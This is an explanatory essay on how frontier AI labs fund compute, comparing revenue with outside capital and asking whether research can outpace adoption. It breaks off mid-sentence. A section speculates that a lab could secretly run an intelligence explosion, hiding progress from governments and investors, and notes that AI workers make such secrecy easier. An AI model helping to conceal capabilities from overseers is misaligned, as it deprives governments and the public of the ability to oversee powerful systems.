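# Do Frontier AI Labs Need Customers to Keep Advancing? Revenue, Outside Capital and the Spread of AI

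## How frontier labs pay for computing power

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of a larger company, that trains the most capable general AI models. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google, Meta and SpaceX each run one in-house. All of these labs depend on compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. A lab can buy specialised chips or rent compute by the hour from a cloud provider, a company that owns data centres and leases out their capacity.

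Compute and skilled staff are a lab's largest costs, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a survey of the industry by three Bank of Italy economists (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in its running series *Data Insights* that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. How far research inside the labs can run ahead of the AI that everyone else uses depends partly on whether customers must pay these bills or someone else can.

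### What compute buys

Labs use research compute to make models. Inference is running a trained model to produce answers or do work, for customers or the lab's own staff.

The final training run that produces a new model accounts for a small part of a lab's spending on research compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind the models it released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they listed their shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu put final runs at about 23% of the total for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai, though the MiniMax figure depends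 heavily on a rough estimate for one video model. A lab that made its final run cheaper would therefore still have to pay most of its research costs, and it pays them before it has anything new to sell.

Research and inference also compete for the same chips. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after using more for research in 2024. If a lab with a fixed stock of chips wins more customers, it has fewer chips for experiments until it buys more with the customers' payments.

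Each generation of models has tended to cost more because much of the labs' progress has come from adding compute. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that computing power per dollar has risen by only about 30% a year, so five times the compute costs nearly four times as much a year later. OpenAI's cloud bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026. Individual models can be exceptions. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI still expected OpenAI's spending on research compute to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

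The supply of chips limits how long this can go on. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Some evidence points to a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock of chips, a separate measure, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Raw computing power is also an inexact measure of useful work. In a year when computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, rose 4.6-fold.

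So far, the leading labs' computing power has grown faster than the world's total. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled. OpenAI could increase its share because the five labs with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of that year. Once the labs can't increase their combined share any further, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry builds more, and the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

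### Where the money comes from

Somebody has to put up most of the money for a data centre well before the site earns anything. A typical one-gigawatt site costs about $38 billion up front and then $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

Sales are the most familiar source of money for computing power. Labs charge businesses for each token (roughly a word) that a model processes, and they sell subscriptions to apps such as ChatGPT. They also occasionally license a model to a partner, as OpenAI has done with Microsoft.

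Labs can sell shares to raise cash they never have to repay. Investors become part owners and hope their shares will rise in value. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it published the prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

Debt has to be repaid with interest, so lenders look for a dependable stream of payments, which a long contract can supply. Anthropic agreed to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips for five years. Based on that agreement, investors committed $34.5 billion in loans to a special-purpose company that buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, a chip company that gains from the deployment, agreed to absorb part of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Epoch AI, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), calls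 this vendor-supported financing. It is a form of supplier credit in which the supplier backs the debt with its own credit and need not lend cash.

A compute commitment is a multi-year contract to buy or lease computing power, and the lab often owes the money whether or not it uses the chips. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. These contracts also help other companies borrow money to build the computing capacity the lab needs.

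A lab inside a larger firm can draw on the firm's profits from other activities, such as advertising, an arrangement economists call a cross-subsidy. Governments can contribute through grants, purchases or ownership stakes, and the United States already offers chip factories incentives under its Chips Act.

These sources of money depend on AI customers to very different degrees. Sales revenue requires customers now. Shareholders and lenders can wait, but most of them are betting on future customers. Advertising profits and tax money don't depend on AI customers.

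### Stand-alone labs and labs with a parent

OpenAI and Anthropic are independent companies that own very little of the hardware they use. The other leading labs belong to companies that own large data centres. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, that would match the computing power of a mixed stock of chips.

| Lab | Parent company | Main source of compute | Estimated compute in use, December 2025 (90% range) |
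|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) |
| Google DeepMind | Google | Google's own chips | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) |
| Anthropic | None | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | Mostly Meta's own chips | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | SpaceX's Colossus data centres | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) |

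The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders cannot see how each firm divides its chips. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta needs a large share for the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Microsoft and Amazon also develop models in-house, but Epoch AI has not been able to estimate the scale.

Money and chips also move between the two groups. Google and Amazon both invest in Anthropic and rent it computing power, and in 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year.

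### Reading the revenue figures

Google and Meta do not disclose what their AI labs earn, as Carpinelli and colleagues point out, so the public debate about sales relies mostly on figures from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both usually report run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, each multiplies four weeks of sales by 13, and Anthropic adds monthly subscriptions multiplied by 12.

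A fast-growing company's run rate is well above the revenue it has taken in. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than $11.5 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Four quarters at $11.5 billion would total $46 billion, but the run rate had passed $65 billion. Revenue had more than doubled from one quarter to the next, so the latest month was far larger than the average of the previous three.

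OpenAI's figures are harder to reconcile. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that its annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. In December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) put the figure at about $50 billion, unchanged in two months. The two figures can't both be right if they measure the same thing. OpenAI told investors that its revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. If sales rose steadily each month, September's would come to about $45 billion a year. The lower figure is safer to use because it is much closer to that estimate.

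Anthropic and OpenAI also count sales through partners differently. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI books only its own share of certain partner sales. Before 2026, its share of Microsoft's sales was $20 in every $100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the sales that Microsoft hosts, so those sales add nothing to its revenue.

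Accounting rules can permit either method. An accounting professor explains in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that the choice depends on whether the lab is the principal in the sale, with control of the customer relationship and responsibility for delivering the product, or only an agent. When that article appeared in September, Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $25 billion higher than OpenAI's. Counting Anthropic's sales the way OpenAI does would have lowered Anthropic's figure by 6–10% and left it roughly $19–21 billion ahead. Counting OpenAI's sales the way Anthropic does makes a larger difference, since a source told Semafor that it could add up to $8 billion to OpenAI's figure, but Anthropic would still have been ahead. Run-rate figures don't show how much a lab can spend on research, which is what remains after the cloud provider's cut and the cost of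 serving customers.

### From capability to diffusion

A lab gains a capability when one of its models can do something new, even if nobody outside the lab knows about it. Release happens when the lab lets outsiders use the model. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to start using it, and diffusion is its spread into everyday use across firms, households and governments.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base the argument of AI as Normal Technology (2025) on a similar sequence. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model, and companies build products on it, such as a code editor. Early users then learn what the product is good for, and finally organisations and laws change to suit it. Jotwell, a journal of scholarly reviews, explains the scheme with an example from law, in which a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool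 that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion means getting law firms to adopt the tool in large numbers.

Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can proceed. Hardly anyone was using OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, nearly a year after their first release, until GPT-5 began switching users to them automatically. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to affect society gradually even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly.

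Release falls between their first stage and their second, and a lab can delay it. The lab can begin internal deployment, the use of its own models for its own work, while the public has only older ones. Revenue does not follow capability exactly either. Anthropic and OpenAI were earning at a combined rate of $105 billion a year by August 2026. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) judge that revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because use of the existing ones is still spreading.

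### Research that speeds itself up

Internal deployment matters most when the work is AI research. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research better. A model might write the code for an experiment, run it, study the results and propose the next one. The lab uses what it has learned to train a successor, which it gives the same job. Each step uses compute but doesn't require a customer. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this process, "closing the loop", the core of its business plan. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it leads to superintelligence, because improving their own design does not let AI systems remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI.

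In the economic feedback loop, better AI brings in money, which buys compute and data, which make better AI. Three arguments address whether research and adoption must advance together. The revenue argument is that they must, because labs have to sell products to pay for growing compute. The outside-capital argument is that investors, partners, parent companies or states can pay instead, so research can advance without broad adoption. The data argument is that research depends on adoption because use supplies information that a lab cannot produce alone.

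## The case that labs must sell products to keep scaling

The revenue argument has five steps:

1. AI progress needs ever more compute.
2. Labs have to pay for compute, or sign binding contracts for it, before it produces anything they can sell.
3. The supply of money that doesn't depend on sales is limited.
4. A lab can therefore keep adding compute only if its sales keep growing.
5. Sales grow only as customers adopt AI or use more of it.

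If all of this is right, a lab whose products stop spreading will soon have to stop expanding its research. The argument depends most on the claim that other funding is limited, because the rest of it establishes only that research is expensive. If investors or governments would cover any expense for as long as the research took, labs could keep buying compute without customers.

The claim that labs must sell products to keep scaling has a strong form and a weak one. In the strong form, outside money is too scarce to cover the cost of scaling. In the weak form, investors and lenders have plenty of money but provide it only while they expect sales to repay them. If the weak form is right, research can advance ahead of adoption for some years, until investors lose patience.

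### Why scaling needs a growing market

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows how steeply the need for compute can rise. A model's error tends to fall in proportion to C^−α, where C is training compute and α is between 0 and 1. Halving the error therefore takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, or about 90 times with values from a 2022 study of scaling. Better chips and algorithms supply part of the increase at no extra cost, but a lab that wants to advance faster than those improvements allow has to spend more.

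Labs may still need to sell products even if AI takes over the research. The futurist Ramez Naam expects that each further advance would still take exponentially more resources. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop, in which AI helps build better AI, would have to be roughly 5–10 times stronger than it is now to sustain itself.

A lab recovers the cost of extra compute only if customers value the improvement it brings, and Fogelson and colleagues explain why some customers might stop valuing it. They imagine two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible. The success rate can't exceed 100%, so as cheap models approach that limit, this engineer has less and less reason to pay for the best one. The other engineer wants an agent that can work alone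 for as long as possible. That length of time has no upper limit, so a model with far more compute behind it can keep its lead. The commercial case for exponential growth in compute depends on how many customers resemble the second engineer.

Scaling up a model has failed to bring commercial success at least once. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as expected from its extra compute, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

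Adoption outside software is also uncertain. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) points out that software developers have been unusually keen customers and that cheaper code leads companies to build more software. By contrast, an insurer that processes claims faster may just have less work to do. Prices are also falling as freely downloadable models improve, so a lab can gain users without a matching rise in revenue.

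### Who makes the argument

Different writers accept different parts of this case, and You and Bye come closest to accepting all of it. They describe a "compute feedback loop", which is the economic feedback loop without data. Their loop includes investment that revenue attracts, so it allows for outside capital as long as that capital follows sales. They describe how the labs have grown and don't claim that other money could never replace sales.

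The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the industry's investments of hundreds of billions of dollars as a bet on uncertain returns, because many firms are struggling to adopt AI. If the investments don't earn revenue, companies may cut them sharply. Training compute would then grow much more slowly than its recent rate of fivefold a year, and progress would depend more on better algorithms. This supports the link between sales and scaling, but it doesn't show how much progress a lab could make with the compute it already has.

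Fogelson and colleagues argue that exponential scaling can continue only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the spending, and they find that so far it has. Their test is whether more compute is worth buying, not whether a lab can afford it. A rich company could decline to buy compute it could easily afford, and a company that cared more about reaching a breakthrough than about profit could buy compute that sales would never justify. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly distinguishes the technical feasibility of further scaling from developers' willingness to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

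Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise slow adoption, but they do not make the revenue argument. *AI as Normal Technology* is about society rather than labs' budgets, and none of the four theses in their more recent essay with Rishi Bommasani, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), concerns how labs pay for research. The three expect capabilities to improve quickly while society adapts slowly, which is compatible with labs developing capabilities long before customers adopt them.

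Their doubts about recursive self-improvement come from a widening gap they see between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and don't depend on money either. In one of their tests, frontier agents wrote AI research papers, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. Someone could combine slow diffusion with the revenue argument to conclude that research must slow down too, but would need to make a separate case about funding.

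### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's results for the first half of 2026 are the best evidence that a lab can pay for frontier research out of sales. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports revenue of $16.28 billion, about 80% of it from businesses that pay by usage. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion, which left nearly $13.9 billion. Research compute cost $9.7 billion, four times as much as serving customers. The remaining $4.2 billion or so went to everything else, including staff. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash flow for the half-year at a positive $3.9 billion.

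Investors paid for most of Anthropic's early research, and customers took over only in the past year or so. In 2023, Anthropic had $41 million in revenue and spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure, according to Lorica, so sales covered less than a tenth of that spending. Revenue per dollar of compute and infrastructure, including the cost of training new models, had reached about $0.40 by early 2025 and was $2.08 in the June quarter of 2026.

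These figures are hard to reconcile. Revenue of $2.08 per dollar of compute implies that compute cost about $5.6 billion in the second quarter. If research and serving together cost $12.1 billion over the half-year, compute must have cost more in the first quarter, about $6.5 billion, even though Anthropic was expanding fast. A temporary discount from SpaceX may explain part of the drop. *OpenAI*, a note for the research firm PitchBook (Rolfes, 2026), mentions such a discount in connection with Anthropic's second-quarter profit. The figures would also be more consistent if the $9.7 billion already included the cost of serving customers. Revenue for the half-year exceeded compute costs either way, at $1.35 per dollar of compute if the two costs are separate and $1.68 if they overlap.

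These results show that sales can pay for research at this scale, but not that sales were necessary, since Anthropic still held most of the money it had raised from investors.

The bills still to come are much larger. By Kahn's count, Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to cloud providers, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. A week later, Anthropic put its total spending commitments, mostly for computing power, at about $895 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). It must pay $70 billion of that before September 2027.

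Anthropic's customers have committed to far less. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and in June the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments. It also told investors to expect slower growth over time.

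Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning alone is weak evidence. But the figures support it. Four quarters of sales at the level of the September quarter would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than the $70 billion due in roughly the same period, and Anthropic must also pay its staff. Without further growth, the company would have to draw on its savings or raise more money.

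A lab would also struggle to save money by doing less research. Models that Anthropic had released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue, according to Lorica. A lab that stopped improving its models would soon be offering old ones to customers who switch quickly to something better, and would risk losing the sales it needs to fund further research.

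### OpenAI's losses and plans

OpenAI is much further than Anthropic from covering its costs. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion, while Anthropic lost $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) notes that OpenAI's operating loss includes pay in shares. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) gives the smaller loss that OpenAI reported to investors, $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion the quarter before despite the jump in revenue.

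The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) puts OpenAI's cash burn, the cash it spends beyond what it takes in, at $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. Dina adds that OpenAI expects revenue to triple from $35 billion to about $105 billion.

Adding revenue to cash burn gives a rough idea of total spending and who pays for it:

| | 2026 | 2027 (forecast) |
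|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $35 billion | $105 billion |
| Cash burn | $45 billion | $40 billion |
| Approximate total spending | $80 billion | $145 billion |
| Share covered by customers | 44% | 72% |

In 2026, savings and outside money cover more than half of OpenAI's spending, which counts against any version of the revenue argument in which labs must sell before they spend. The 2027 forecast fits the argument much better. Spending would rise by $65 billion while cash burn fell by $5 billion, so revenue from customers would cover the entire increase.

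That forecast is ambitious. OpenAI's run rate held at about $50 billion through November. Even if sales rose in a straight line from there, the run rate would have to reach about $160 billion by the end of 2027 to bring in $105 billion that year. OpenAI has also missed recent forecasts. In July, Rolfes reported that the company expected to burn about $27 billion in 2026, but it now expects to burn $45 billion.

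The plans for later years rely on sales even more. Rolfes describes an OpenAI plan to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030, tied to a revenue target of more than $280 billion. To reach that target from July's run rate of roughly $25 billion, revenue would have to grow 75–80% a year for more than four years. More recently, Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) put the company's compute commitments through 2030 at $750 billion. According to Dina, OpenAI projected in a July presentation that between 2026 and 2030 it would spend $278 billion more than it took in.

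OpenAI is having trouble raising even a small part of that sum. It has cut the target for its current funding round to $20 billion and given investors more time to decide. Borrowing is expensive for it because it has no credit rating from the major agencies. This is some evidence that outside money has limits, but investors may be objecting mainly to the price. The round values OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, and they might supply the same money at a lower valuation.

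### How fast revenue has grown

According to You and Bye, the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. It roughly tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew 3.5-fold in about the first eight months of 2026. The totals are inexact because they combine Anthropic's gross sales with OpenAI's net sales, and because the dates of some reports are uncertain.

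Growth showed signs of slowing within the year. The combined figure nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again. Anthropic then slowed more clearly. Its quarterly revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter, according to the research firm Sacra, but by only 47% in the third.

Anthropic's revenue growth recovered in October. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, calculates that the company's run rate was about $71 billion at the end of September, up from a reported $65 billion at the end of July. It rose by about $10 billion in October, to $81 billion, after rising by about $3 billion a month in August and September. One strong month can exaggerate the trend, and Anthropic has warned that growth will slow, possibly sharply.

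The slower quarter also ended Anthropic's brief period of operating profit. It lost $567 million that quarter, when it paid more for short-term computing capacity, after making $974 million in the June quarter. But Sacra notes that the quarter's costs included about $2 billion for matching charitable donations, without which Anthropic would have made a profit. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash over the first nine months of the year.

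### What the revenue buys

Renting a gigawatt of AI computing capacity costs roughly $12–15 billion a year on a long contract. That range seems reasonable given Epoch AI's figures for construction costs. Spreading the $38 billion construction cost over four years and adding $0.9 billion a year to run the site gives about $10.4 billion a year, before the owner pays interest or takes a profit. The table converts revenue into gigawatts at the rental price.

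| Revenue | Yearly rate | Gigawatts it could rent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, January 2026 | $30 billion | 2.0–2.5 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.0–8.8 |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | $81 billion | 5.4–6.8 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $50 billion | 3.3–4.2 |
| OpenAI's target for 2030 | $280 billion | 18.7–23.3 |

These are upper limits, because no lab can spend all its revenue on compute. Anthropic spent 60–74% of its revenue on compute in the first half of 2026, depending on how it accounts for the cost of serving customers. At those shares, October's sales would cover the rent on 3.2–5.0 gigawatts of compute for research and serving customers combined.

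That is about 1.7 to 2.6 times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, but it may not be enough for long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites projections that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4–16 gigawatts if current growth continues. Holding that much capacity for a year would cost $48–240 billion. Anthropic's sales, at their October rate, would cover the low end and leave $21–33 billion a year for everything else. The high end would take two to three times the company's current sales. Although a training run lasts less than a year and the lab could use the chips for other work before and after, it would still need a contract for them.

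### Has the limit ever held a lab back?

Revenue has grown so quickly that the limit may not matter. At recent growth rates, the cost of compute for frontier training nearly quadruples each year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew by almost the same factor in eight months. If sales have always kept up with costs, the labs may never have had to hold back research for lack of customers, so their past growth can't show whether a shortage of customers would have forced them to.

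However, a limit can affect a lab's plans even if the lab never runs out of money. Labs order compute years ahead, based on the sales they expect. If they expect lower sales, they sign smaller contracts, and outsiders see no crisis. OpenAI may have done this. According to Rolfes, the roughly $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments cited in autumn 2025 had become about $600 billion of planned compute spending by February 2026, with a revenue target attached. The two totals may cover different periods, so they are only weak evidence that OpenAI cut its plans to fit its sales.

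The margin for error is also small. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the September quarter, so its revenue per dollar of that spending had already fallen from $2.08 to about $1.70. If its compute bill grew fourfold a year while its revenue doubled, the ratio would halve each year, to $0.85 after one year and about $0.43 after two, roughly where it stood in early 2025. Sales would stop covering compute within a year, even with revenue growth that, as You and Bye point out, is extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue.

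Growth could easily slow that much. You and Bye suggest that this year's surge may have come from coding agents becoming widely useful around the end of 2025. ChatGPT had a similar effect when it was new. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, but growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Another jump in what AI can do might set off another surge, but the labs would have to pay for the research first.

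The sceptic is still right that a lab's spending depends only loosely on its revenue over a year or two. OpenAI is burning about 80% more cash in 2026 than it had forecast, and its losses have not stopped it from spending. Anthropic also expanded for years on money that did not come from customers. But the gap between revenue and spending is now much larger. In 2023 Anthropic's revenue fell about $390 million short of its compute bill. OpenAI's cash burn in 2026 is more than 100 times as large, and the company is struggling to raise even a sum less than half the size of that burn.

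## The case that research can run ahead of sales

Supporters of the outside-capital argument expect research to run much further ahead of sales once AI can do AI research. A lab would then gain more from using its best systems to develop their successors than from selling access to them. It could sell weaker models for extra income and rely on outside capital for the rest of its funding. Wide adoption could wait until the research had succeeded.

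People who make this case often run together three claims:

- The decisive stretch of research may need little new money, because AI can improve algorithms on chips the lab already has.
- People who are not customers may supply whatever money the research does need.
- A few customers may be enough, so a lab can earn its keep without AI spreading widely.

Any one of these would make research less dependent on adoption, but each needs its own evidence. Evidence that investors are generous doesn't show that algorithms can replace chips. A lab with a few rich customers still depends on sales, so its success would support most of the argument that labs need revenue, while showing that research can advance without AI spreading widely.

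### Better algorithms on existing chips

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes how cheap automated research can be. Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, so cheap experiments on small models may not replace expensive ones on large models.

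AI can also help labs get more work out of their chips. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so Anthropic warns against concluding that a lab could speed up its real training runs this much and hardly need new data centres.

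Better evidence comes from METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They attribute perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but with much less confidence.

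METR also saw convincing evidence that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This supports the claim that AI can speed up research without a matching increase in spending on training. It does not show that a lab could make the same progress on a fixed stock of chips, because training compute may still have grown, though no faster than before, and the lab also uses compute to run agents and experiments.

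Automation may even make researchers want more chips. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that implementation now takes almost no time. Another described colleagues who "spam 10 ideas" at a system of agents to see which ones work, and every idea they try needs compute. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, though the company noted that its compute had also grown significantly.

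Favaro and Clark acknowledge a related limit, Amdahl's law, which holds that the slowest parts of a process cap its overall speed. If researchers spend half of a project waiting for experiments to run, making everything else instantaneous only doubles their pace. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck. In the essay's most extreme scenario, in which AI systems build their own successors, the pace of progress depends entirely on compute and on how quickly the systems find more efficient algorithms. Such a lab might not need customers to keep improving its models, but it would have a strong reason to buy as many chips as it could afford.

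### Money without broad adoption

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, depends on investors providing money well ahead of sales. According to *Finance and AI Timelines*, an essay written in reply, data-centre investment in the scenario reaches half a trillion dollars a year by 2026. The valuation of the leading lab, which the essay treats as OpenAI, roughly quadruples to $1 trillion on revenue of only $26 billion. Sales help justify the valuation, but investors are mostly paying for what the technology might become.

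If anything, these financial projections were too low, though the essay called them "somewhat unrealistic". OpenAI now expects more revenue in 2026 and is seeking a higher valuation than the scenario projected, while the industry's capital spending is approaching twice the scenario's figure.

The essay forecast that investors would soon want profits. It argued that Wall Street was valuing AI as a useful technology, no more transformative than the search engine. OpenAI was then worth about four times as much as Anthropic, which made sense if investors were betting on a famous consumer brand rather than on the first lab to build superhuman AI. A recession or falling stock market would end investors' patience. Within 12 to 18 months, labs would have to turn to advertising or office software, and research would slow, because an AI that does research earns nothing until it leads to something far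 more powerful.

Two parts of that forecast look wrong. By June 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, more than OpenAI, according to Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026). Labs also did not have to choose between research and products, because coding agents both bring in revenue and help inside the lab. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase.

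This doesn't prove the outside-capital argument. Anthropic's valuation rose along with its sales, so its sales may have attracted the investors. The warning about a recession also still applies, because investors may become less willing to wait in a downturn.

However, shareholders would have trouble forcing Anthropic to put sales first. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of the board. Unhappy investors could sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones, but that would matter only if Anthropic needed more of their money.

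If investors lost patience, frontier research might move to richer institutions instead of stopping. People who replied to *Finance and AI Timelines* pointed out that Google was already at or near the frontier and could fund research from its own profits. They also expected the United States and China to use state money before either accepted defeat.

Private companies have paid for enormous projects before, although usually over many years. Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell financed Gorgon, a gas project in Australia that cost about $54 billion. OpenAI expects to burn almost as much cash in 2026 alone.

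A lab could also earn money from a few businesses that make a large profit per skilled employee, such as trading firms. It could sell them limited access to its strongest models, build specialised models for them or start its own trading business. The public might see little of the technology that funded the research.

### Could a lab keep it secret?

Some people worry that a lab could secretly go through an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that it soon surpasses people in almost every field. The lab would have reasons to hide it. Rivals might spend more to catch up, and foreign spies might try to steal the model. Its own government might shut the project down, take it over or demand secrecy for military reasons. AI workers would make secrecy easier, because a lab can monitor everything they do, erase their memories and employ fewer people who might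 talk.

Funding is harder to reconcile with secrecy, because investors look for users and revenue, and a secret product has neither. But the lab could keep selling weaker models and finish most of its data centres before the fastest period of AI progress began. From outside, a data centre that serves customers looks much like one that runs research agents.

Sceptics reply that the evidence so far points against secrecy. Public products help labs recruit staff and raise money. Cheap models also tend to follow close behind the best ones, which makes a small hidden lead less valuable. A large lead would most likely go to one of the biggest companies, and governments could watch a few firms more easily than dozens.

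Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 mostly supports the sceptics. It published internal data on automated research in June, and METR's review of its records followed in the summer and autumn. But Anthropic would not let METR publish everything it saw. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the redacted material included forecasts for future models, and that Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster.

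How much a lab must reveal also depends on who funds it. A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to describe its plans and risks. Google and Meta can pay for research without disclosing what their AI labs earn, and a government could classify an entire project. Outside capital therefore allows secrecy only if it comes from certain sources.

### What the labs plan to do

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus describes "closing the loop" as something the company must do to avoid losing to its rivals. Supporters of the outside-capital argument can point out that Anthropic's central plan is to improve its own research, and that it is asking shareholders for money on that basis. Supporters of the revenue argument can answer that a company afraid of losing to rivals cares about its customers and hopes self-improving research will keep them.

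The prospectus is more specific about how far the process has gone. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress: a year must bring as much improvement as two years would have brought before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain, as opposed to extra staff or chips, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. Anthropic changed its account of this threshold twice within about two weeks, as Zinner shows by comparing the filings:

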